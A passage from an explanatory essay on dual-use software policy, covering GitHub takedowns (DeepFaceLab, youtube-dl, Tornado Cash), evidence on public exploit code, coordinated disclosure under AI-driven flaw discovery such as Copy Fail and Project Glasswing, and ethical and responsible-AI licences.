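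Deleting the links would not change what the program can do, but it would make it harder for a beginner visiting the page to find a community that will teach him how to make sexual deepfakes. The design test can therefore reduce promotion of abuse while leaving the software available to everyone else. However, a maintainer can usually pass the test by editing a README. The test may also produce fairer results than GitHub's older practice, which the leaders of the project that Widder and colleagues studied had found inconsistent.

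It is unclear whether GitHub then removed DeepFaceLab. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), an American campaign group that had pressed GitHub for a stricter policy, announced in *VICTORY! Microsoft's GitHub Takes Concrete Steps to Combat Image-Based Sexual Abuse* that GitHub had removed several repositories, including DeepFaceLab. But iperov's *DeepFaceLab* repository carries a notice that its owner archived it on November 13, 2024, and archiving makes a project read-only but leaves it public. GitHub may have removed the repository temporarily, but NCOSE's announcement is not good evidence of a permanent removal.

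Tucker and colleagues confirm that GitHub removed some projects under the new rule and let others make changes, but they give no numbers. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the rule has slowed the growth in "nudification" projects that NCOSE (2024) complained about in a letter to GitHub shortly before the company proposed the rule.

### When the law decides

Legal threats can make a host remove code that its own policy allows. In October 2020 the Recording Industry Association of America demanded that GitHub remove youtube-dl, a program that downloads online videos, claiming that the program broke copy protection. GitHub complied, and developers objected that archivists, journalists and people with disabilities relied on the program. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, explained to GitHub that youtube-dl didn't bypass any protection. GitHub restored the program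 after its maintainer dealt with some test examples that referred to copyrighted works. Lawyers and engineers at GitHub now review every claim that code breaks copy protection before the company acts.

Sanctions put much more pressure on a host, because breaking them can be a crime. Tornado Cash is a cryptocurrency mixer, which pools many people's deposits so that outsiders can't easily tell who paid whom. People use it both for ordinary financial privacy and to launder stolen money. The mixer runs as smart contracts, programs stored on a blockchain, and its developers had given up the power to change the main ones. On August 8, 2022, the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, citing among other things $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers. GitHub took down the project's repositories and suspended its developers' accounts.

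The removal took away code that people were studying, but it didn't stop anyone from laundering money, because the contracts kept running. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University who used the code in teaching, published a copy on GitHub with the Electronic Frontier Foundation's support. In September the Treasury explained that Americans could lawfully copy the code, publish it and teach with it. GitHub then restored the repositories, at first as read-only, about six weeks after removing them. It had withheld code that was lawful to publish all along, though its quick removal was understandable, since sanctions impose strict liability and the Treasury had given no guidance on source code.

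In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its authority, because smart contracts that nobody can change are not "property" it can sanction. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*.

The criminal cases against the developers continued. A Dutch court convicted Alexey Pertsev of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison, and he appealed. American prosecutors charged Roman Storm and Roman Semenov in August 2023 but have not been able to arrest Semenov. In August 2025 a jury in New York convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the charges of conspiring to launder money and conspiring to evade sanctions. The conviction carries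 up to five years in prison, according to the DeFi Education Fund, a group that lobbies for decentralised finance.

Storm has asked Judge Katherine Polk Failla to acquit him, arguing that the evidence was legally insufficient (The Defiant's *Tornado Cash Developer Roman Storm Awaits Judge's Ruling on Acquittal Bid*). In August 2026, with that motion still pending, she moved his retrial on the two undecided charges to April 26, 2027 (The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027*, 2026).

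Prosecutors charged Storm over more than putting code on GitHub. They argued that he and his partners ran a business, maintained the website through which most people used the mixer, and profited from it while they knew that criminals were customers. The DeFi Education Fund therefore overstates the risk when it warns that, if the conviction stands, the government could prosecute "any software developer whose code is later misused by third parties". Still, open-source maintainers also run websites and answer users' questions, so a broad ruling could frighten those who do only that. In February 2026 members of both parties in Congress introduced a bill to protect developers from such prosecutions.

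### Export controls mostly leave published code alone

Export law, where the term "dual-use" is most common, applies to some attack tools. Since 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among about forty countries on exports of weapons and dual-use goods, has covered some software for creating and controlling "intrusion software". Researchers feared they would need a licence to tell a foreign colleague about a flaw, and in 2017 the member countries added exceptions for disclosing flaws and responding to attacks.

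These controls generally do not apply to software its author has made freely available to the public. A company may therefore need a licence to sell an attack tool privately to a foreign customer, but not to post similar source code publicly online. Encryption was once an important exception. American programmers needed a licence to publish encryption code online until courts began to treat source code as protected speech in the 1990s and the government relaxed the rules in 2000. Some authors who publish unusual forms of encryption still have to notify the government by email.

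The exemption makes sense if the law is meant to control access to secrets, because publication ends secrecy. But a law with this exemption gives no protection against dangerous code that someone chooses to publish. The US government followed the same reasoning in January 2025, when it issued export controls on the parameters of the most capable AI models but exempted open-weight ones. It announced that May that it would withdraw the rule.

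### Does public exploit code lead to more attacks?

Figures from the Exchange case could support either side. Using data from the security company RiskIQ, Microsoft counted about 400,000 vulnerable Exchange servers on March 1, 2021, a little over 100,000 on March 9 and 82,000 on March 12. About three quarters of the servers had been fixed before Jang published, and the pace slowed afterwards. Public code can't have been the main reason people installed the fix, but it may have persuaded some of the remaining administrators, who were probably the slowest or the least well informed.

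Attacks rose sharply after Jang's post. Check Point, another security company, saw attempts against its customers increase from 700 on March 11 to more than 7,200 on March 15. GitHub had already removed the code by then, so removal didn't prevent the increase. We also can't tell from these figures whether Jang's code contributed to it, because the flaws were widely reported, criminals had their own exploits, and another researcher published a more usable one that weekend.

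Exploitation of the Log4j flaw followed a similar pattern. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, found the first attempt to exploit it on December 1, 2021, about nine days before the flaw and exploit code became widely known. It saw mass exploitation only after that. A few attackers evidently knew about the flaw first, and many more learned of it from the publicity. But the news, the exploit code and the fix all came out at nearly the same time, so nobody can say how much of the increase the code caused.

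Bilge and Dumitraş (2012, *Before We Knew It*) studied this more systematically, using records from 11 million computers that ran Symantec's security software. They identified 18 flaws that attackers had used before the public knew about them. The secret attacks lasted 312 days on average. After disclosure, the number of attacks grew by a factor of 2 to 100,000, depending on the flaw. This is strong evidence that secrecy limits how many people are attacked but leaves the first victims exposed for a long time. The study measured the effect of disclosing a flaw, not of publishing an exploit for it. It also relied on records of executable files, so it missed attacks that left none.

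*Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder and colleagues, 2020) examined about 76,000 flaws and found that only about 4 percent had public exploit code within a year. *Improving Vulnerability Remediation Through Better Exploit Prediction* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2020) found that attackers had exploited 5.5 percent of the flaws disclosed between 2009 and 2018, and that about half of the exploited flaws had published exploit code. Attackers therefore often manage without public code, but such code appears to be much more common among exploited flaws than among flaws in general, even allowing for differences in how the two studies counted it.

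This correlation has at least three possible explanations. Public code may help attackers, researchers may write exploits for flaws that attackers are already using, or both groups may choose flaws in the most popular software. Detection can also skew the data, because security companies use public exploits to write attack signatures and so are more likely to notice attacks that resemble published code. To separate these effects, researchers would have to delay the publication of randomly chosen exploits and compare the results, which nobody seems to have done.

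The evidence suggests that timing matters. Publishing an exploit before a fix exists gives attackers a way to attack that most users can't defend against, though it may force a slow company to fix the flaw. A few days after the fix is released, skilled attackers can often work out the flaw from the fix itself, so a public exploit mainly helps less skilled ones. Months later, the users still at risk are mostly those who never update, and defenders have had time to test their systems.

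### The dispute over Metasploit and Mimikatz

A proof of concept usually exploits one flaw and becomes less useful as people install the fix, while general attack tools stay useful for years. In 2011, the French programmer Benjamin Delpy released Mimikatz, which extracts passwords from the memory of Windows computers. One participant in GitHub's consultation wrote that Mimikatz had been instrumental in fixing weaknesses in how Windows handles passwords, and that "basically every attacker" uses it too.

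Both statements are close to the truth. Delpy had warned Microsoft about the weakness, but the company at first dismissed it because an attacker would already need control of the computer. After Mimikatz became popular, Microsoft changed Windows so that new versions no longer kept passwords in that form by default. But in 2017 NotPetya, a Russian attack that spread from Ukraine and cost companies around the world billions of dollars, used code based on Mimikatz to move between computers. Many victims had installed the relevant security updates on most of their machines, but NotPetya used stolen passwords to reach those machines too.

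Criminals and governments use such tools heavily. In 2020, the security company Recorded Future counted more than 10,000 servers controlling other people's computers. Metasploit accounted for 10.5 percent of them and Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool with many pirated copies, for 13.5 percent. Some probably belonged to companies lawfully testing their clients' defences. The same year, Paul Litvak of the security company Intezer searched malware samples and published reports for traces of 129 open-source attack tools, and found that their users ranged from petty criminals to state hackers.

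Critics conclude that these tools save attackers years of work. Supporters reply that criminals would write or buy their own, and that private tools would be harder to recognise. The point about recognition is fairly strong, because a security company can study Mimikatz and program its products to detect it. The claim that criminals would write or buy their own is convincing for governments and rich criminal gangs but not for everyone else. Litvak found that attackers seldom adopted tools that were hard to understand, which suggests that ease of use matters. He proposed that developers make their tools less convenient or build in distinctive features that defenders can detect.

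Public tools also help defenders decide which fixes are urgent. A participant in the GitHub consultation had seen companies raise the priority of a fix when Metasploit added an exploit for the flaw. He suggested that GitHub allow only basic proofs of concept for the first 30 days after a fix, and ready-to-use exploits after that. This would have given slower organisations more time to install the fix while still letting researchers study the flaw. But GitHub would have had to judge how finished each exploit was, and authors could have posted the full versions elsewhere. GitHub left the timing of disclosure to researchers, though it encourages them to work with the maintainers of the affected software.

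## How does coordinated disclosure work, and can it survive AI that finds flaws?

Researchers who find a flaw can usually choose when to make it public. Most follow coordinated disclosure, telling the software's maintainers privately and publishing only after a fix or a deadline. Until then, everyone who knows of the flaw observes an embargo, an agreed period of silence. An embargo protects users as long as hardly anyone else finds the flaw in the meantime. In 2026, AI models made flaws much easier to find, and some projects shortened their embargoes or gave them up for flaws found with AI.

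### From private report to public advisory

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in the Linux kernel that lets any user of a computer take full control of it. *Security bugs*, a page in the kernel's documentation, normally asks her to write privately to the maintainers of the affected code. She has to say which versions have the flaw and supply a reproducer, a short program or list of steps that triggers it. The maintainers use the reproducer to confirm the report and later to check that their fix works. If nobody can reproduce the flaw, the maintainers don't treat it as a security problem.

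Most people get the kernel through a distribution such as Debian, and each distribution has to build and test its own update. Once the maintainers have accepted a fix, the researcher can warn the distributions through linux-distros, a private mailing list that the security project Openwall runs for their security staff. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* allows members to use what they learn only to protect their own distribution's users, and forbids them to warn their customers early. A distribution can join only if it has fixed security flaws publicly for at least a year and normally releases fixes within ten days of a flaw becoming public.

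The embargo on linux-distros can last at most 14 days, and Openwall prefers less than seven. When it ends, the researcher must describe the flaw on oss-security, a public mailing list, in enough detail for people outside the private list to fix it. She may hold back a working exploit a little longer, but Openwall encourages her to publish it within 30 days.

The kernel's security team will delay a fix for up to seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases, starting when the fix is ready, but the 14 days on linux-distros start with the first message, even if no fix exists. The kernel documentation therefore tells researchers not to contact the distributions until the maintainers have accepted a fix. This has caused friction for years. In *Kernel security reporting for distributions*, jsegitz (2023), an employee of the Linux company SUSE, called the 14-day requirement the major problem with the arrangement.

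### Why embargoes have deadlines

Without a deadline, a company that learns of a flaw can postpone the fix indefinitely, because its customers don't know they are at risk. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the convention as publishing the flaw 90 days after discovery or, if a fix comes sooner, about 45 days after the fix, so that users have time to install it. The deadline on linux-distros is much shorter because the distributions should only need to package a finished fix, and because every extra person who knows about a flaw might leak it.

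*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, by Arora, Telang and Xu, uses an economic model to study whether deadlines make companies fix flaws faster. In the model, a company chooses when to release a fix, and a public body chooses how long to keep the flaw secret. The company usually waits longer than is best for society because its customers bear much of the cost of an attack, so the public body should shorten the secret period to get the fix released sooner. A longer period doesn't always produce a better fix.

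Arora and other colleagues also tested the effect of publicity on real flaws from the early 2000s. They estimated that once a flaw was public, a company was about two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. A simple plot of some of the data, by the blog Shape of Code (2016), seems to show the opposite, with faster fixes for privately reported flaws. Both results can be right, because people don't choose at random which flaws to publish. If they keep the most serious ones private and companies fix those first, privately reported flaws will appear to get fixed faster even if publicity speeds up fixes.

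These results are mostly about companies with paid staff, and volunteers may respond differently. At GNOME, which makes a widely used Linux desktop, the developer who tracked security reports from 2020 found that maintainers either fixed a flaw within about three weeks or didn't fix it at all. They therefore hardly ever used the last two months of a 90-day deadline. Publishing a neglected flaw did sometimes help, because other contributors would then try to fix it.

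### Fixing flaws without announcing them

The kernel developers also have an older approach, which the programmer Jeff Kaufman calls "bugs are bugs" in *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (2026). The reasoning is that almost any error in the kernel might help an attacker, so developers should fix errors quickly and in public without saying which ones are dangerous. Each version of the kernel includes thousands of changes, and an attacker would have to examine a great many to find the few that reveal a flaw worth exploiting.

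This also hides important fixes from the people who need them. In an exchange on oss-security, the developer Willy Tarreau said that he removes unneeded details from the descriptions of his changes and releases the fix quickly. Yves-Alexis Perez answered that people who build on the software can't examine every change and "definitely miss things". Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026) replied to Perez in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act would soon require all projects to report their security fixes. That overstates the act's reach, because its reporting duties don't cover every security fix and won't apply to many small projects.

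AI makes silent fixes easier to spot. Kaufman gave one such kernel fix to three AI models, and all three identified it as a security fix. When he showed them only the changed lines, without the description, Gemini rated it as certainly a security fix, ChatGPT as likely and Claude as unlikely. He ran each test once and included no ordinary changes for comparison, so the models might also raise many false alarms. But an attacker can tolerate some false alarms if checking a change costs almost nothing.

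### How likely is someone else to find the flaw?

A simple formula shows why the number of searchers matters so much for an embargo. Let N be the number of people or teams looking for flaws in the same software, p the chance that any one of them finds this flaw on a given day, and t the length of the embargo in days. If they search independently, the chance that at least one of them finds the flaw before the embargo ends is

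P = 1 − (1 − p)^(N × t)

The table assumes that p is 1 in 10,000. Its numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured p.

| Searchers | 7 days | 14 days | 30 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7% | 1.4% | 3% | 9% |
| 200 | 13% | 24% | 45% | 83% |

The formula multiplies N by t, so twenty times as many searchers create the same risk in a twentieth of the time. An embargo of four and a half days with 200 searchers is as risky as one of 90 days with ten. Better tools also increase p, which shortens the safe period further.

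In reality, searchers who use the same model are not independent. They may all find the same easy flaws within days and miss the harder ones. If a researcher has just found a flaw with a public AI model, others can probably find it too, so the risk is higher than an estimate based on the average value of p. A flaw that only an unreleased model can find is safer for a while.

But a second discovery is harmful only if the finder attacks someone or publishes the flaw. If 10 of the 200 searchers are criminals, the chance that at least one of them finds it within 90 days is 9 percent, not 83. Immediate publication would reveal the flaw to all ten. So even a high chance of rediscovery doesn't justify immediate publication unless publication also leads to a much faster fix or lets users protect themselves.

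### Copy Fail and Dirty Frag

At the end of April 2026, a Linux kernel flaw called Copy Fail became public. It let an ordinary user take full control of a computer. The security firm Theori had found it with the help of its own AI tools, according to The Record's *Dirty Frag Linux kernel hit by second major bug*. Openwall's record of reports to the linux-distros mailing list has no entry for Copy Fail, so distributions evidently got no advance warning through that list.

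A participant on oss-security called it a "pretty disastrous disclosure all round". He blamed the reporters for not following the process, but also thought the process was opaque and seemed hostile. Kroah-Hartman asked whom it was hostile to, and suggested it could only be distributions that don't follow the kernel's stable releases. Many distributions maintain an older kernel and add selected fixes, so they need to know which fixes are urgent.

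The researcher Hyunwoo Kim realised that the repair for Copy Fail was incomplete. On April 30 he privately reported related flaws, later named Dirty Frag, and Kaufman writes that Kim shared a patch the same day. Kuan-Ting Chen independently reported one of the flaws nine hours after Kim did. The developers followed their usual practice of fixing the flaw in public without mentioning its importance. According to Kaufman, someone noticed the change, worked out what it meant and made that public.

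On May 7 Kim notified linux-distros and asked for a five-day embargo. It lasted just under four hours because an unrelated person had published an exploit. Kim then released his own explanation and exploit at the maintainers' request. He wrote that no patch existed, although a fix for one of the two Dirty Frag flaws had been in the kernel's source code since May 5. He probably meant that distributions had nothing ready for users to install.

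Dirty Frag shows how the two customs can undermine each other. The public fix revealed the flaw while the distributions were still supposed to be keeping it secret. The case is weaker evidence of how quickly people rediscover flaws in general, because Copy Fail had just drawn attention to that part of the kernel. Theori said its own scans had found more flaws there.

### More reports than maintainers can handle

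The linux-distros list received 139 reports from January to October 2026, with 3 in January and 22 in October, according to Openwall (2026). The monthly counts vary a lot, with only 9 in September, and they understate the growth in reported flaws because projects began to put many flaws into one report. For example, the maintainers of the download tool curl sent four reports about four flaws in March, but one report about 24 flaws in October.

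The list has mostly kept to its short embargoes. The median was 6.7 days for the whole period and 5 days in October. The longest embargo lasted almost 58 days and served no useful purpose. The sender of the report had asked for 90 days to deal with a supposed flaw in the software that starts Linux computers, and the eventual public post described the report as "AI slop".

Genuine reports can also overwhelm maintainers. Anthropic has used Claude Mythos Preview and other models to search open-source software for flaws as part of Project Glasswing. Coopersmith (2026) noted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* that by May 22, 2026, the company had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects and knew that 97 had been fixed. By November 2, it had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew that 629 had been fixed (Anthropic, 2026). The share with a known fix doubled from 6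 to 12 percent, but the number without one rose from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

In May, Anthropic said the number of fixes was low partly because most reports were still within the 90-day period. That no longer explains the November figures. Even if all 629 fixes were for flaws reported by May 22, almost 1,000 other flaws reported by that date would still have had no known fix more than five months later. Some of the 1,000 may be duplicates or mistakes, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. But some maintainers had also asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed time to write fixes.

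Anthropic's own checking can't keep up either. By November, its models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94 percent as real. Of the 5,087 reports that reached maintainers, Anthropic sent 3,225 without this review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings.

These figures don't include the more than 10,000 serious flaws that Anthropic's roughly 50 partners had found in their own software by May. The partners are often better able to fix what they find. Mozilla, for example, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. It has paid engineers who know the code, whereas many of the projects that Anthropic scanned depend on volunteers.

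In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) found it "weird" that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving details. Overworked maintainers probably explain much of why so few were fixed, but outsiders couldn't verify Anthropic's claims.

Anthropic partly addresses this by publishing a hash for each flaw, a short string of characters calculated from a file that describes the flaw. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the file, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the description hasn't changed. A matching hash doesn't show that the flaw is real or serious. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the listed dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it calculated the hash.

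In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared the published records with Anthropic's totals. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data about flaws. The summary gave 421 fixed flaws, but the detailed list showed only 202. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent as critical or high severity, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that way. In November, Anthropic reduced three of its totals, mainly because many reported findings duplicated others of its own. Schneier's doubts about the data were therefore partly justified, though the evidence doesn't suggest that most of the flaws are imaginary.

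Garrity also found 18 flaws that developers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. Someone else may have discovered them, or a developer may have removed them by chance while changing the code. Either way, the delay in checking had made Anthropic's reports useless.

### Should AI-found flaws be public at once?

In April 2026 Jeremy Stanley, who helps handle security reports for the cloud software OpenStack, asked other maintainers whether embargoes still made sense. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026) was tempted to assume that anyone could easily find a flaw that an AI model had found. He also worried that developers were leaking secrets by using public AI services to write fixes, because the companies might train later models on what the developers typed.

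Stanley's colleagues replied that some business contracts forbid such training, and that new information took about six months to reach a public model, which is longer than OpenStack's 90-day limit. They added that searching with AI still takes time and money. Stanley also had more practical reasons for going public. His team had so many private reports that it was accidentally breaking embargoes, and public reports would let many more people help. He decided to keep reminding colleagues to use embargoes only when necessary. OpenStack still sent six of the 22 reports that linux-distros received in October.

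The kernel developers went further. In May, Linus Torvalds proposed treating any security bug found by AI as public, in a message that Peisach (2026) quotes in *Documentation*. Under the kernel's instructions, reporters who use AI to find a bug now "must treat it as public". The stated reason is that, in the security team's experience, several researchers tend to find the same bugs, often on the same day. The team has not published figures, but it sees more kernel reports than anyone else. Coopersmith noted that developers of the DNS servers BIND, Unbound and PowerDNS had reached similar conclusions about embargoes.

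Opponents of immediate publication say it helps attackers and puts maintainers under pressure. One opponent made this argument in a message to Stanley's thread, quoted in Bachmeyer (2026), and added that private reports let volunteers work at their own pace. The kernel's rule is meant to limit the danger by having reporters keep the reproducer private. But according to the same instructions, AI tools can often write a reproducer, so an attacker who reads the public description may soon have one.

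The kernel's rule also depends on reporters admitting that they used AI, and someone who wants a private discussion can leave that out. GNOME avoided this problem by shortening its deadline for every report from 90 days to 30, starting on August 1, 2026. The person who tracks its security reports thought the kernel's approach "pretty extreme" and unkind to maintainers. Thirty days suits GNOME because maintainers who fix a flaw usually do so within three weeks.

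Someone still has to enforce a deadline. The person who tracked vulnerability reports for GNOME was tired of the work and planned to stop accepting new ones on November 1. When he announced this, nobody had agreed to replace him.

Short deadlines can also lead to bad fixes. The May 5 kernel patch for one of the Dirty Frag flaws accidentally made another flaw exploitable for about nine days, according to a message that Schaumann (2026) quotes in *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)*. In August the developers of the text editor Emacs used an embargo of about three days for a flaw that let an attacker run commands, and in October they had to correct an incomplete fix. Neither case proves that haste was the cause. According to the kernel documentation, secrecy can make fixes worse too, because a small private group may not test all the ways people use the software.

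Including a tested fix helps whether the report is private or public. Lucas Holt, another participant in Stanley's thread, thought that people who publish AI-found flaws should at least use their AI to write a patch. The kernel documentation now calls for one, and says that many AI tools are better at writing code than at judging it. It also calls for short, plain-text reports that don't speculate about consequences. Tarreau, who wrote these rules, explained that unverified reports waste maintainers' time, while reports whose senders have checked both the bug and the fix usually meet the kernel's standards (Greg KH (2026) quotes him in *Documentation*).

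Maintainers still have to review the fix, though, and a rush of urgent patches from strangers gives an attacker a good opportunity to slip in a harmful one. The Minnesota researchers' deliberately flawed patches were also small fixes for real bugs. A maintainer who trusts a patch because it comes with a convincing security report could make the software less safe.

Immediate publication is most reasonable for a project like the kernel, where many people look for flaws and many developers can fix them. For a small library with one overworked maintainer, it would reveal a flaw to attackers before anyone is ready to fix it. A few weeks of secrecy and a tested fix would serve such a project better. If the maintainer doesn't respond, publication at the end of that period might attract someone else to help.

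### A flaw with no maintainer to tell

Coordinated disclosure assumes that somebody can fix the flaw. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about flaws that hardly fit this assumption. While testing its unreleased models, each company had separately found flaws in part of the cryptography that internet security depends on. These flaws are in the mathematics itself, so correcting one program would not remove them. Everyone who uses the affected methods has to switch to different ones.

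The companies told the US government first and consulted it about what to publish and when. They have not named the affected methods or explained how they found the weaknesses. They said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers, did not have the same weaknesses. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to this cryptography by the first half of 2027, instead of several years later.

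Anthropic had shared much more in July, when *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explained in detail how to attack HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. It could be that open because neither attack affected any system in use. In December, publishing as much detail could have given attackers a method to use against systems that will take months or years to replace.

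Secrecy is easier to justify here than for an ordinary software flaw, because people can protect themselves without knowing the details. An administrator can start replacing old cryptography as soon as she hears that the new standards are safe. But the vague warnings caused confusion. On December 2, three federal bodies said in a statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat, while the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat" in a separate notice, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets.

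The embargo may also be hard to maintain. Two companies found weaknesses separately, and they acknowledge in their statement that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research. Other researchers now know from the announcement that there is something to find. Governments have mixed interests because agencies such as the NSA both protect communications and intercept them, although the NSA urged people to switch quickly here. The companies have given no date for publishing the details, and no outside body like linux-distros can make them set one.

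## Can a licence forbid harmful use?

Once code is public, the licence is the main legal tool its author has left. Some developers have written licences that forbid harmful uses, first for ordinary software and later for AI models. These licences can influence companies that want to obey the law, but they do little to stop people who intend harm.

### What a licence can control

Copyright gives the author of a program the exclusive right to copy, change and distribute it. A licence gives other people permission to do these things, and the author can attach conditions. Under the MIT licence, one of the shortest and most popular, people may do almost anything with the code as long as they keep the copyright notice. If a company deletes the notice and sells the program, it no longer has permission and the author can sue. In 2008, in a case about software for controlling model trains, an American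 appeals court confirmed that free-software authors can sue for infringement when someone breaks such conditions.

Conditions on use are legally weaker because copyright is mostly about copying. In 2010 another American appeals court held that players of the online game World of Warcraft broke a contract but did not infringe copyright when they used bots, programs that play automatically. The game's terms banned bots, but the ban had nothing to do with the rights that copyright protects. An author whose licence forbids surveillance might face the same problem. She could still sue for breach of contract, but she would have to show that the user had agreed to the licence and usually that the breach had cost her money.

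### Why open-source licences allow every use

The Open Source Definition's rule goes back to a licence for SPICE, a circuit simulator from the University of California. The licence forbade the South African police to use the program. In *Sorry, Ms. Ehmke, The “Hippocratic License” Can’t Work*, Bruce Perens recalls coming across this licence after apartheid had ended. South Africa by then had Black police officers, and they still couldn't use SPICE, though the police had never needed it. Perens wrote rules against such restrictions into the Debian project's guidelines, which later became the Open Source Definition.

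Clause 5 of the definition forbids discrimination against any person or group. Clause 6 forbids restrictions on using a program in a particular field, such as business or genetic research. The reasons the Open Source Initiative (OSI) gives in its notes are mainly practical. It wants as many people as possible to be able to contribute, and it wants commercial users to feel welcome. A licence may remind people of export controls but may not include them as its own terms, because the restriction could then outlast the law, as the one on SPICE outlasted apartheid.

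Defenders of the rule also argue that restrictions are vague and mainly burden honest users. The programmer Douglas Crockford released some widely used code on the condition that people use it "for Good, not Evil". The condition probably didn't deter criminals, but company lawyers couldn't tell what it meant. In 2016 the Apache Software Foundation barred its projects from including code under that licence.

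Restrictions from different authors also add up. Stallman, in *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*, points out that people disagree about what is harmful. He supports medical experiments on animals, for example, while the animal rights group PETA once proposed a licence against causing pain to any animal with a backbone. An operating system has hundreds of components, and if each had its own list of banned uses, users would have to check every list before starting a task. Stallman thinks most users would switch to proprietary software. Developers couldn't combine restricted code with code under the GNU General Public License (GPL), which doesn't let them add further restrictions. A standard list of banned uses would reduce the checking, but authors would first have to agree on it.

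### The Hippocratic License

In September 2019 the programmer Seth Vargo took down Chef Sugar, a library for the software company Chef's products, after learning that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was using it through Chef. The company soon put a copy back online, as the open-source licence allowed. It later gave in to the protest and agreed not to renew its ICE contract, according to It's FOSS's *The Great Open Source Divide*.

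Coraline Ada Ehmke, a programmer who wrote a popular code of conduct, responded with the Hippocratic License. She took the MIT licence and added a ban on activities that knowingly harm "underprivileged individuals or groups". The OSI replied that this was not an open-source licence. Perens objected that even successful free software causes economic harm, because it can put a competitor out of business. He also argued that the wording would forbid a war against an oppressive government, since the losers would be underprivileged.

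Ehmke soon changed the wording to forbid harm that violates the United Nations Universal Declaration of Human Rights, as Boing Boing's *The Hippocratic License* (2019) reported. This gave users a text to consult, but the declaration is broad and doesn't explain how it applies to a software company. Lawyers helped to write version 2.0, which let an author notify a user of an alleged violation, wait up to 90 days for a response and then end the licence. *Skimming Hippocratic License Version 2.0* (Mitchell, 2020) noted that the licence had no process for deciding whether the user had done anything wrong. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2020) reported another complaint, that the licence also bars a company from *allowing* forbidden uses. To comply, a company might have to monitor its customers.

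An FAQ for *The Hippocratic License* argues that the licence doesn't conflict with the Open Source Definition because it targets activities rather than groups or fields of endeavour. This isn't convincing, because a field consists of activities, and someone whose whole business is a forbidden activity can't use the software for it.

Supporters have a better argument, which is that a licence can make abuse more expensive even though it can't prevent it. If Palantir, a contractor for ICE, depended on a restricted library, it would have to replace the library or risk a lawsuit. The cost would be significant only if many important projects adopted such licences. Few have, according to The Turing Way's *‘Ethical Source’*, a guide for researchers. Ehmke founded the Organisation for Ethical Source in 2020 to promote the wider movement. That March she wrote that many people in its working group doubted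 that licensing was the best strategy. DeVault (2020), in *Thoughts on the subject of ethical licenses*, replied that open source was too important to experiment with.

### Responsible AI licences

Use restrictions became much more common with AI models. In 2022 BigScience, an international research project organised by Hugging Face, released its language model BLOOM under a Responsible AI License (RAIL). The image generator Stable Diffusion came out soon afterwards under a similar licence, OpenRAIL-M. Both licences let people use, change and sell the model for any purpose not on a list of forbidden ones. For Stable Diffusion, the forbidden purposes include exploiting children, spreading false information to harm others, giving medical advice and predicting whether someone will commit a crime.

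The restrictions are meant to pass to every model derived from the original. If a developer trains Stable Diffusion further on pictures of furniture and publishes the result, she must include the same restrictions as enforceable terms, and so must anyone who adapts her model. The licence also covers a new model that someone trains on Stable Diffusion's outputs to make it perform similarly. But if one person in the chain leaves the restrictions out, later users may never learn of them, and it would be hard to argue that those users had agreed to them.

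Companies adopted similar terms. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (2025) reports that Meta's Llama models, Google's Gemma models and many of DeepSeek's models have use restrictions. It adds that PEReN, a French government body that advises on digital regulation, prefers models that are very open but whose licences forbid unethical use.

The Free Software Foundation rejected RAIL licences as nonfree and unethical in April 2026, in a statement quoted by Slashdot. One of its objections is that RAIL licences don't require developers to publish their training data or source code, so a company can appear responsible while keeping control over its users. That is a fair warning about marketing, but it doesn't show that restricting use is harmful. The foundation's preferred licence, the GPL, also imposes conditions, but mostly on distributing software.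 Distribution is easier to check than use, because a buyer can find out whether the seller will supply the source code but can't see what other people do with a model in private.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) published its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. *OSI board AMA at All Things Open* (Brockmeier, 2024) reports that the board spent much of a public meeting the next day answering concerns about it. The definition requires that people can use a system for any purpose without asking permission, which rules out RAIL licences. Developers must also publish the parameters, the code and detailed information about the training data. Many critics wanted the definition to require the data itself. Version 1.0 was still current in November 2026, according to the OSI's *Open Source AI Salons and What's Next* (2026). Few well-known models meet the definition, even among those whose licences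 allow every use. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the required information about data.

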